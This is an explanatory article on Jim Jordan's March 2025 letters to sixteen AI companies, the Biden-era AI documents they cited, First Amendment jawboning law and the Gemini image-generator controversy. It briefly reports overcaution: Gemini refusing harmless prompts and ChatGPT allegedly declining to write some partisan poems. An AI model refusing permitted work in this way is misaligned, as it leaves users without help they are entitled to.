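# Jim Jordan's March 2025 letters to sixteen AI companies over alleged AI censorship

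## What the letters asked for

On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman from Ohio and chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen technology companies about the moderation of their artificial intelligence (AI) models. Moderation here means controlling what a model takes in and produces, by filtering its training data, training it to refuse some requests, and screening users' inputs and the model's outputs. Jordan asked for records of the companies' dealings about moderation with the administration of President Joe Biden, which had left office seven weeks earlier. He alleged that federal officials had pushed AI companies to censor lawful speech and had described this as preventing "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". In Biden-era documents, harmful bias refers to AI outputs or decisions that treat groups of people unfairly. Algorithmic discrimination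 occurs when an automated system treats people unequally, without justification, because of a trait such as race or sex.

Jordan based his inquiry on House rules that, by his account, give the House Judiciary Committee oversight of civil liberties, including how AI regulation affects them. The wording about AI comes from the committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025), which its members adopted on 15 January 2025, two months before the letters. Those rules assign the Subcommittee on the Constitution and Limited Government matters including constitutional rights, civil liberties and "the effect of the regulation of artificial intelligence on the foregoing subjects". That remit fits an inquiry into what federal officials did, but it fits less well when the inquiry is into how a company moderates its own model with no official involved. The difference matters because the request was very broad.

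### The request to OpenAI

Jordan's letter to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opens with the allegation. It describes an inquiry into "how and to what extent" the executive branch had coerced or colluded with AI companies, a phrase Jordan repeated in the public announcement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. This wording assumes that some coercion or collusion took place. MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) uses "whether" instead, which makes it a more open question. Jordan had reason to word it as he did because the committee had already argued in a December 2024 report that federal AI policy threatened free speech.

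Then comes the request. Jordan asked for all documents and communications from 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025 about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of content, inputs or outputs. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, which gets the legal form of the letters wrong but quotes their text, gives the object of all this as any "AI model, training dataset, algorithm, system, or product". Jordan listed four categories of records:

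- exchanges with the executive branch
- exchanges with foreign governments working with it
- exchanges with third parties
- the company's internal discussions

He set a deadline of 27 March 2025, two weeks away, and told the company to preserve its relevant records in the meantime.

Taken literally, the subject of the request covers most of what an AI company's safety staff do. Stripping child sexual abuse images from a training dataset is a deletion, and so is removing a novelist's books after a copyright complaint. Refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen is a restriction of output, and so is a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from swearing at customers. Nvidia, one of the sixteen recipients and mainly a chipmaker, publishes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for restricting what a language model takes in and puts out. The words Engadget quotes don't limit the request to political speech,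 or even to lawful speech.

How much a company would have to hand over depends on how closely the four categories are tied to government. Engadget took the internal records to be those about the company's discussions with the administration, which would exclude an engineer's memo that no official had prompted. Jordan's announcement supports that reading, since it refers to documents and communications "with the Biden-Harris Administration". But a cautious company lawyer with two weeks to answer would look first at the wording of the subject matter, which has no such limit. The third-party category is also loosely worded. AI companies routinely hire outside testers and consult academics and advocacy groups about what a model should refuse, usually without any official involved.

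The dates are odd for an inquiry into the Biden administration. The period ends on the day Biden left office, which excludes the companies' dealings with his successor, but it begins more than a year before he took office, during Donald Trump's first term. About a fifth of the period falls within Trump's presidency, so Jordan's wording would also cover any pressure from Trump's first administration, although the committee's title for the letters mentions only "Biden-Harris". Nearly three years of the period also precede the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and two of the recipients, Anthropic and Inflection AI, did not exist at its start.

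Jordan also gave a legislative purpose. According to the announcement, the committee wanted the records "to inform legislative reforms to protect Americans' civil liberties" as AI develops. American courts treat Congress's power to investigate as an aid to its power to make law, so a committee that may later want a judge to enforce its demands has good reason to put its legislative aim in writing at the start.

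### Why these sixteen companies

The letters went to Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The list is strange if the aim was to cover the companies whose chatbots people talk to. Engadget remarked that Adobe and Nvidia do not run speech platforms. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is missing, though its chatbot, Grok, was widely used. TechCrunch raised the possibility at the time that Musk's closeness to Trump was the reason.

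A simple explanation for Jordan's choice of recipients is that they match the sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trust to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024, except that Jordan wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House announcement preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that followed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined last, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional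 Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

xAI never signed. Neither did Perplexity or Midjourney, which also received no letter and whose absence Musk's friendship with the president cannot explain. The signatory list accounts equally well for two recipients from outside the United States, Cohere of Toronto and Stability AI of London. None of this proves what was in Jordan's mind, but a match of sixteen out of sixteen leaves little for a theory about Musk to explain.

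### The federal documents the letter cites

Jordan based his allegation on a handful of federal documents, beginning with the voluntary commitments companies agreed to in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three of the eight commitments mention bias. In the first, companies promise to red-team their models, which means testing them with deliberate attacks, for risks involving weapons of mass destruction, hacking, the control of physical systems and self-replication, as well as "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". In the sixth, they promise to publish reports on new models that discuss, among other things, "effects on fairness and bias". In the seventh, they promise to prioritize research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy".

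So the companies promised to test for bias, report on it and study it, but they did not promise that a model would give or withhold any particular answer. The White House's announcements of July and September 2023 presented a stronger pledge than the agreed text. Both describe the seventh item and then add that the companies "commit to rolling out AI that mitigates" these dangers, which is a promise about the product rather than research. Of the two phrases at the center of Jordan's complaint, only "harmful bias" appears in the commitments. "Algorithmic discrimination" comes into the letter's argument from Biden's later executive order on AI.

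The commitments had no enforcement clause, and Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) called them "non-binding". In the preamble, the White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

Jordan next cited three parts of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.1, Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards" (Federal Register, 2023). The guidelines, which companies did not have to follow, were to include guidance on red-teaming and a generative AI companion to NIST's existing framework on AI risk.

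Section 4.2 did require companies to report to the government. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require the reports. Developers of the most powerful models had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set a definition, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

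For the period before NIST issued its guidance, section 4.2 lists test results concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", but not bias. Elsewhere in the order, Biden defined red-teaming as a search for flaws that include discriminatory outputs, so test results reported to the government could in principle have covered them. Even then, section 4.2 required a company to report the results, not to change what its model produced.

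In section 7.1 of his order, on civil rights, Biden told the attorney general to help agencies enforce existing federal law where AI was involved. He also told the attorney general to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss preventing discrimination by automated systems, including algorithmic discrimination. The section created no new offense. The statutes behind it already applied to companies and continued to apply regardless of what happened to the order.

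The AI Safety Institute was set up within NIST in 2023 to test advanced AI models and write guidance on them. In August 2024 it signed agreements with two of Jordan's sixteen recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, that gave it access to major new models before and after release for joint research on their capabilities and risks. It planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety, and Jordan's second category seems to cover foreign partners of this kind. According to a White House summary, the institute's July 2024 draft guidelines dealt with the misuse of powerful models to harm people, public safety or national security.

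The last document is the national security memorandum on AI that Biden issued to federal agencies in October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers who agreed to have their models tested, and directed the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models within 180 days. It lists discrimination and bias among the risks of the agencies' own use of AI.

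| What Jordan cited | Did it bind the companies? | Position on 13 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023–24 | No | In effect by their own terms, with no penalty for dropping them |
| Order 14110, section 4.1 (guidelines) | No, it bound NIST | Revoked |
| Order 14110, section 4.2 (reporting) | Yes, for the largest models and clusters | Revoked |
| Order 14110, section 7.1 (civil rights) | Not directly, though existing statutes did | Revoked, statutes unchanged |
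| AI Safety Institute agreements, August 2024 | Only the two companies that chose to sign | Not publicly cancelled |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | No, it bound agencies | Under review, not publicly revoked |

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register (2025), that told officials to review everything done under the old order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where they could not do this immediately, they were to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. The old order was the only document on Jordan's list that had imposed a general duty on AI companies, and it had been revoked 52 days before he wrote. His inquiry was about the past, and about whether pressure had been applied through documents that were mostly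 not binding. Most of the argument over the letters depends on the courts' test for when government persuasion becomes unlawful coercion.

### A letter and not a subpoena

A chairman's letter is a written request for documents, and refusing it carries no legal penalty by itself. A subpoena is a formal order to produce documents or testify, which Congress can try to enforce through contempt proceedings or the courts. In contempt proceedings, the House votes on contempt and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute (Fortune, 2023). Jordan subpoenaed Meta and four other large technology companies in February 2023. That July, his committee was preparing contempt action against Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, although Meta said it had delivered more than 50,000 pages since the subpoena.

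Jordan's March 2025 letters were requests, though he could have issued subpoenas instead. Under the House Judiciary Committee rules, the chairman can issue a subpoena without a vote. He must consult the senior member of the minority party, at that time Jamie Raskin of Maryland, and show him a draft at least one calendar day ahead, though he can skip this in an emergency. The House had also just renewed Jordan's subpoena and litigation powers for 2025 and 2026 (Hudiburg, 2025, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*).

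Jordan's requests were somewhat different from ordinary ones because he could follow them with subpoenas. A company lawyer reading his letter would have known this, and also that the letter carried no penalty yet. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, a published list of its correspondence, includes a later case in which subpoenas followed letters. It lists eight health insurers that received letters about alleged fraud on 15 December 2025, and lists all eight again, under the word "Subpoena", on 9 February 2026.

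Jordan sent the companies letters, not subpoenas. The one to OpenAI is a request with a deadline and a preservation notice, and no order comes with it. The committee's announcement also calls them "letters". MLex reported on the day that Jordan "wrote to" the companies, and House (2025), in Bloomberg's *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*, described letters to top executives. Engadget wrongly reported that Jordan "has sent subpoenas to sixteen different tech companies". Nguyen's *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke*, in The Verge, and AppleInsider's *House Judiciary Committee subpoenas Apple over AI censorship* made the same mistake.

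Jordan sent the sixteen AI companies letters rather than subpoenas, as the committee's own list shows. His staff label subpoenas as such. Eight entries dated 26 February 2025 read "Subpoena to" Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and others, for information on foreign censorship, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) also calls them subpoenas. An entry dated 6 March is a subpoena to Alphabet about an alleged censorship campaign with the Biden administration. The sixteen AI entries, dated 13 March, come directly after it. Five have "letter" in their titles and none has "subpoena". Apart from small variations like this, the titles differ only in the company's name, and Engadget describes the same request going to each company.

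The dates suggest how the mistake came about. Jordan had issued nine real subpoenas to technology companies in little more than two weeks, all about censorship, and five of those companies were also among the sixteen. The same list can also mislead because it includes OpenAI and xAI "on Subpoena" in March 2026. Those entries concern communications with foreign governments, as the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) makes clear, and are unrelated to the AI letters.

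## The committee's case that federal work on AI bias was censorship

Jordan's letters to the AI companies relied on an argument his staff had published twelve weeks earlier in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, an interim staff report dated 18 December 2024. The report was issued by the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, both of which Jordan chaired. It describes two threats to free speech. In the first, officials or their partners use AI to find and suppress what people post online. In the second, officials influence how companies train AI models, or what the models may answer, so that some views never reach the user.

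Committee staff could cite grant records as evidence that the government was paying for AI tools to police speech. The claim that officials had shaped AI models was much harder to support, since staff had to show that a model answered differently because of something an official wanted. The March 2025 letters dealt with this second claim.

### Tools for policing speech

The grants came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research. On 6 February 2024 Jordan's committee released a report on them and held a hearing. It also subpoenaed the agency for its internal records the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators counted nearly $40 million in awards, including $13 million to three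 universities and a software company. The University of Michigan received $750,000 for WiseDex, a tool meant to help platforms apply their misinformation rules.

At the hearing, Jordan read from notes of the university's pitch to the NSF. According to the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), the researchers offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The researchers had used the word about their own work, which is evidence against the view that Jordan invented the charge.

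Kelly Armstrong, a Republican from North Dakota, said at the same hearing that AI would make matters worse. The volume of posts has limited how much a large platform can moderate, he argued, but software could remove that limit and block a post on a barred topic before anyone sees it. He also argued that by paying researchers instead of restricting speech directly, the government avoided the strict review that courts apply to such restrictions.

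The grants are good evidence that federal money went into tools for moderating posts, but weaker evidence of government censorship, because the Michigan team was pitching its tool to platforms, which would have decided whether to use it and on what. Democrats on the House Science Committee called the inquiry a "year-long intimidation of scientists" in a statement that Valerie Foushee's office published as *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024). The projects that Jordan and Armstrong described dealt with what people post and believe online, so we can learn almost nothing from them about why a chatbot answers as it does.

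### From a voluntary request to a changed model

The committee's argument about the models themselves has five steps:

1. Terms such as "harmful bias" and "misinformation" are subjective, so officials can turn them against views they dislike.
2. Federal agencies hold power over AI companies' future.
3. A company cannot freely refuse a request from an agency with that power, even when the agency calls the request voluntary.
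4. The companies did what the administration asked.
5. The administration's preferences therefore entered the models.

The claim about subjective terms is easiest to defend for "misinformation". At the hearing, Jordan gave the example of the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He said people were censored for merely raising the question, and American intelligence agencies have since treated it as open. In its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST listed "information integrity" among twelve risks. The heading covers content that blurs fact and opinion as well as material for disinformation campaigns. A developer following that guidance would have to decide what counts as misinformation, or guess what officials thought counted.

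Engineers can measure some kinds of "harmful bias" with little room for politics. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its main AI models, describes tests built around known stereotypes, such as assumptions about which jobs men and women do. On one of these tests the average score was close to zero, on a scale from −1 (the model counters stereotypes) to 1 (it reinforces them). But the researchers kept to tests with clear right answers because, they explain, defining a good response for a general-purpose model is "highly contextual". Outside those tests somebody has to make a judgment, and the committee's worry about who makes it is reasonable.

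Committee staff set out a timeline of federal frameworks from 2021 to 2024 to show sustained pressure. The White House science office began work on a "bill of rights" for AI in October 2021 and published it a year later, with protection from algorithmic discrimination as one of its five principles. NIST released its AI risk framework in January 2023. The voluntary commitments, Executive Order 14110 and NIST's generative AI guidance had all followed by July 2024. Most of these measures were not binding, but companies could reasonably expect binding rules to come next. The timeline is weaker evidence of the Biden administration's motives, because Congress had ordered the NIST framework in a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, before Biden's inauguration. That law names fairness and bias among the subjects the framework must cover.

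The best quotation for the claim about power comes from Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff. On the day the first seven companies made their commitments, he told NPR that the White House would use "every lever" it had in the federal government "to enforce these commitments and standards" (Michigan Public, 2023). Voluntary promises are not normally enforced, and an executive who heard this might well have thought of antitrust cases, federal contracts and the rules still to be written.

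Zients then said "we do need legislation", and NPR's reporter noted that the White House had no exact outline for holding companies to their word. He made the same two points to Axios that day, saying that the administration would pull every lever and would work with Congress on a law, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). His remarks can be read as a threat or as an admission that the White House lacked the powers it wanted. Either reading partly supports the committee's case, because a company has reason to please officials who are openly seeking authority over it. However, Zients did not name a view that he wanted a model to stop expressing in either interview.

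### The social media precedent

Committee staff had more than inference to support the idea that the Biden administration leaned on technology companies, because Jordan's committee had spent two years collecting records about social media. At the February 2024 hearing, Jordan described White House staff pressing Facebook and YouTube over posts they disliked, and said both companies gave way because they needed good relations with the White House on policy. "We call that coercion," he added. He also quoted an internal Amazon email in which an employee tried to work out whether the administration was asking the company to remove books or was more concerned about search results. The email fits the committee's theory well, because a vague request can have a wide effect when a company's staff have to work out what officials want.

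The committee's most valuable document was a letter from Mark Zuckerberg to Jordan dated 26 August 2024, published by Meta (2024). Zuckerberg wrote that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" in 2021 to censor some COVID-19 content, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not been more outspoken. He also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", and that Meta owned its decisions, including enforcement changes it made "in the wake of this pressure".

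Each side quotes only half of Zuckerberg's letter. The letter is strong evidence that the pressure happened and that Meta's enforcement changed afterwards. It is also evidence from the head of the company that Meta could refuse and sometimes did, since he describes officials' frustration when his teams disagreed. Zuckerberg may have had reasons to please Jordan, whose committee had been preparing contempt proceedings against him a year earlier, but he also had an interest in not appearing to take orders from anyone.

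A less famous passage may help the committee more. Zuckerberg recalled that before the 2020 election the FBI had warned Meta about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. When the *New York Post* published a story on that subject, Meta temporarily demoted it while fact-checkers reviewed it, and he now thought this was a mistake. In his account the FBI gave a warning, and he mentions no request to suppress the story. If a general warning was enough to make Meta suppress a true story, general guidance about "harmful bias" could make an AI company overcorrect too. (The FBI gave that warning while Trump was president, which is one reason to see the problem as larger than one administration.)

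The social media evidence is not about AI models, and Zuckerberg did not mention them. The committee had messages in which officials complained about particular social media posts. For AI, it had frameworks, public remarks and published commitments, and a general promise to study bias is very different from a White House aide asking for the removal of a meme.

Staff also pointed to the administration's contacts with European regulators. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, carries heavy fines, and a company that changes a model to comply might not keep a separate version for Americans. On this view, officials who could not constitutionally restrict speech at home could help foreign regulators restrict it. In April 2024, the United States and the EU announced a dialogue between the EU's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. But regulators consult each other on many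 subjects, and the committee would need to show what the American officials asked for.

### Gemini as the test case

Google's Gemini is the one case the committee could cite of a model visibly failing in the way its theory predicts. In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it changed the race of historical figures, for example by drawing Nazi-era German soldiers as Black or Asian. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public 2024). He was using "bias" for a fault caused by Google's attempt to avoid bias, which lends some support to the committee's complaint about the word.

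In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. He gave a commercial reason for the tuning: Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. He did not mention the government, but Google would have had little wish to volunteer that it had acted under pressure, so his silence does not settle whether it had.

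Jordan wrote to Alphabet in March 2024 asking for records about Gemini and any part the executive branch had played in it. The Gemini technical report had already disclosed a link to the White House. It says Google chose outside testers for their expertise in areas "including those outlined within the White House Commitments" and in Biden's executive order. Those areas included "representational and distributional harms", such as stereotyping. The commitments therefore influenced who tested Gemini and what they looked for.

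The link is weaker than it first appears. The same list includes "neutrality and factuality", so Google had also chosen testers who could find political slant or false history. The testers designed their own methods and wrote their reports independently. They tested a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra, a language model, but Google built the image feature on a separate model, Imagen 2. The technical report does not connect the testers' findings with the tuning that Raghavan described.

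In an April 2024 interview, a Google employee told committee staff that external testing was the only commitment Google was not already meeting when it signed. This is the most direct evidence in the staff report that a White House request changed what an AI company did. It is also relevant to the committee's claim about bias work, because the external testing commitment was one of those that mentioned bias and discrimination. A defender of the committee's case can fairly say that the one new thing Google did for the White House was to let outsiders look for the faults the White House cared about, and that a few months later Google released a product that overcorrected for them.

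But the employee described only a sequence of events and did not say that the outside tests caused the tuning. The testimony also creates a difficulty for the committee, because if Google was already meeting every other commitment, it was working on bias before the White House asked it to promise to. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* similarly described the whole package as formalizing and expanding some measures already under way. The committee could reply that the earlier work was itself a response to pressure from 2021 on. That is hard to argue in Google's case, because the company published a principle against creating or reinforcing "unfair bias" in June 2018, in the middle of Trump's first term.

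Committee staff seem to have known the limits of their evidence. They wrote that the administration's efforts "may have" influenced Gemini, which fairly described what they had in December 2024 and was a good reason to ask for more documents. Jordan's letters three months later went much further and assumed coercion or collusion.

### Lukianoff's warning

One of the committee's witnesses offered another explanation for slanted models. Greg Lukianoff is president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that had opposed jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to change what speech it carries or produces. He told the February 2024 hearing that his main concern about AI on college campuses was "the inherent bias that we are already baking into it". By "we" he meant people on the left, his own side of politics, and he did not say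 that federal officials had introduced the bias.

As an example, Lukianoff said his organization had asked ChatGPT to write a poem on why Jordan was the best politician in the country, and it refused. When they repeated the request for every member of the subcommittee, he said, it refused only for Republicans. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, replied by entering into the record twelve poems that her staff had obtained from ChatGPT 3.5 with much the same prompt. Eleven praised Republicans, including Jordan. Both accounts may be true, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, but a handful of poems is weak evidence either way.

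Lukianoff (2024) makes a better argument in his written testimony, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*. He started from the idea that people arrive at knowledge by a decentralized process of testing and correcting each other, which he thought AI could speed up enormously. He argued that heavy regulation would hinder this process by leaving the field to a few established companies on good terms with the government. Those companies would then decide, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", which ideas and even which questions were permissible, and everyone would inherit their biases with no rival model to check them against. He wanted many competing models instead.

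This is perhaps the strongest part of the committee's case, because it does not depend on proving that an official pressured anyone and would hold even if everyone at NIST had acted in good faith. But it concerns what regulation might do, and an inquiry into the Biden administration's conduct between 2021 and 2025 needs evidence of what officials did.

### What the committee wanted Congress to do

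Staff ended *Censorship's Next Frontier* with four recommendations:

- The government should stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and datasets where these concern "misinformation" or "bias".
- It should not fund research related to censorship.
- It should not work with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship.
- It should avoid needless AI regulation that gives officials leverage over companies.

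The first would rule out much more than coercion. Read literally, it would stop NIST from publishing optional advice on how to test a hiring program for race discrimination if a private company might use the advice. The last is close to Lukianoff's position, and someone could accept it while doubting all of the staff's allegations about Gemini.

Staff also backed two bills that members had introduced with social media in mind. Senator Rand Paul and Jordan introduced the Free Speech Protection Act on 20 July 2023, the day before the White House announced the first AI commitments. According to *Dr. Paul, Chairman Jordan Fight to Protect Americans’ First Amendment Rights* (2023), from Paul's office, the bill would bar federal employees and contractors from using their positions to censor protected speech, with mandatory penalties for violations. The Censorship Accountability Act, introduced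 five days later, would let citizens sue federal employees who violate their First Amendment rights. Jordan's committee sent that bill to the full House in July 2024, but The Lobby News' *Censorship Accountability Act* (2023) records no floor vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

Neither has become law. Paul reintroduced the Free Speech Protection Act in January 2025, and by June 2026 it had not moved beyond the Senate Homeland Security Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Free Speech Protection Act* (2025). Paul chairs that committee. A Senate version of the Censorship Accountability Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, also in January 2025, and LegiScan's *Censorship Accountability Act* (2025) lists no action since. In the House, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who had sat on Jordan's select subcommittee, introduced a related bill. It went to the House Judiciary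 Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *First Amendment Accountability Act* (2025). Any of these bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

In June 2026 Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights. She cited both the NSF report and *Censorship's Next Frontier* in support of the bill in her office's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. Her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), describes federal censorship by AI as a "future threat".

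## The case that there was no censorship, and that the inquiry is itself pressure

Critics of the committee can accept that Biden officials talked to AI companies about bias and still deny that this was censorship. Under the First Amendment, officials may try to persuade a company to drop speech they dislike, but they may not coerce the company into dropping it. Jawboning, or informal government pressure on companies, can be either persuasion or coercion.

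### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. In its notices, the commission pointed out that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the local police also had the lists. A police officer then visited to check how the distributor had responded. The distributor stopped circulating the books. The commission had no power to punish anyone and said it was only giving advice, but the Court held that the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats.

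The main modern authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had privately told the insurer Lloyd's of London that she would care less about its unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. She later issued letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties with the NRA. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. It had heard no evidence on them, and the appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

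The justices endorsed four factors that appeals courts use as a guide, none of them decisive alone:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- the official's power over the company
- whether the company perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

Parts of the Vullo ruling help Jordan's committee. Under it, an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to punish them. Vullo's guidance letters were mildly worded, but they still counted against her because the justices read them together with the private meeting. So calling the Biden White House's AI commitments voluntary is not a complete defense of it.

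The Supreme Court case that seems closest to the committee's allegations is *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that none of them had standing, the right to sue. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of something one of those officials did.

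The majority said it was not deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It accepted that they had played a role in some moderation decisions, but said the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, had often begun doing so before the officials contacted them, and sometimes refused requests. The main weakness it saw in the record was that nobody had traced a particular removal to a particular official.

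Politicians have often described this ruling loosely. Two lower courts had accepted much of the claim that official warnings about disinformation violated the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court left it open. But at a hearing on 12 February 2025, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025), Jamie Raskin said the courts had ended up "rejecting" that claim. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, more accurately said that the plaintiffs lost because they could not link officials to specific acts of censorship. He then asserted that such a link could be shown for the Biden administration, which is still disputed.

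The parties to *Missouri v. Biden* settled in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove protected speech. It lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' posts on five named platforms. Officials may still give companies information and say publicly that a post is wrong. Judge Terry Doughty signed the decree, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

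Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, presented the settlement as proof. In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), his office announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The decree quotes President Trump saying so, but it also provides that, apart from what it states explicitly, nobody may treat it as an admission or as evidence that the allegations were true. It is weak evidence in any case, because the Trump administration was settling a complaint about its predecessor with people who largely shared its view. Two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take federal health jobs. The Justice Department (2026) also settled a related suit about social media, *Berenson v. Biden*, but neither settlement concerns AI companies.

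### The test applied to Biden's AI policy

The closest thing to a public threat is the remark by Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, about using "every lever". A threat need not be explicit, and an executive might have taken the remark as one. But Zients named no penalty and was talking about a package that dealt mostly with security and testing. The evidence in *Murthy* was more pointed. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook, had written: "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." Others had publicly raised changes to antitrust law.

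The committee has a good case that the White House had the power to punish AI companies, but a poor case that NIST did. The president directs agencies that can sue a technology company or buy its products. NIST's AI guidance was optional. A company might still have worried that a regulator or a court would adopt it later, but that possibility is a much weaker threat than the one Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's.

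The committee's case is weakest on whether the government demanded that companies suppress any particular opinion. The distributor in *Bantam Books* received a list of titles, Vullo named the NRA, and White House staff complained to platforms about individual posts. Biden's AI documents don't identify any opinion that a model should stop expressing. Committee staff can plausibly answer that vague wording makes companies cautious, but the vaguer the request, the harder it is to show that a company suppressed an opinion because of the government rather than for its own reasons.

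The remaining question is whether any company changed a model because of the pressure. The Google employee's testimony about external testing shows a change in procedure, not in Gemini's answers. Because Google had already worked on bias, the committee also faces the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, which is that the company may have acted for its own reasons.

On the public record, Biden's AI policy probably does not meet the legal test for coercion, mainly because there is no known demand about particular speech and no known change that resulted from one. An undisclosed email could change that conclusion. The *Vullo* case depended on a private meeting, so the committee had reasonable grounds to request private communications.

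A broader legal test would help the committee. In *Murthy*, the appeals court had held that even without coercion, officials could be responsible for a platform's decisions if they "significantly encouraged" them, by becoming entangled in the decisions or controlling them in practice. It found that two agencies had done this without coercing anyone. The Supreme Court expressed no view on that standard. Even under it, asking a company to test for bias falls short of controlling its answers. A looser standard would also have drawbacks, since officials have legitimate reasons to talk to people who publish. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported neither side in *Murthy*, urged the justices to avoid a standard so broad that it would chill First Amendment activity.

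### What the AI Safety Institute tested

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute published evaluations of two models that it had carried out with its British counterpart. They are the best public evidence of what federal staff did with early access to a company's model. The institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports on only the first three. Neither evaluation lists political content or bias as an area of testing.

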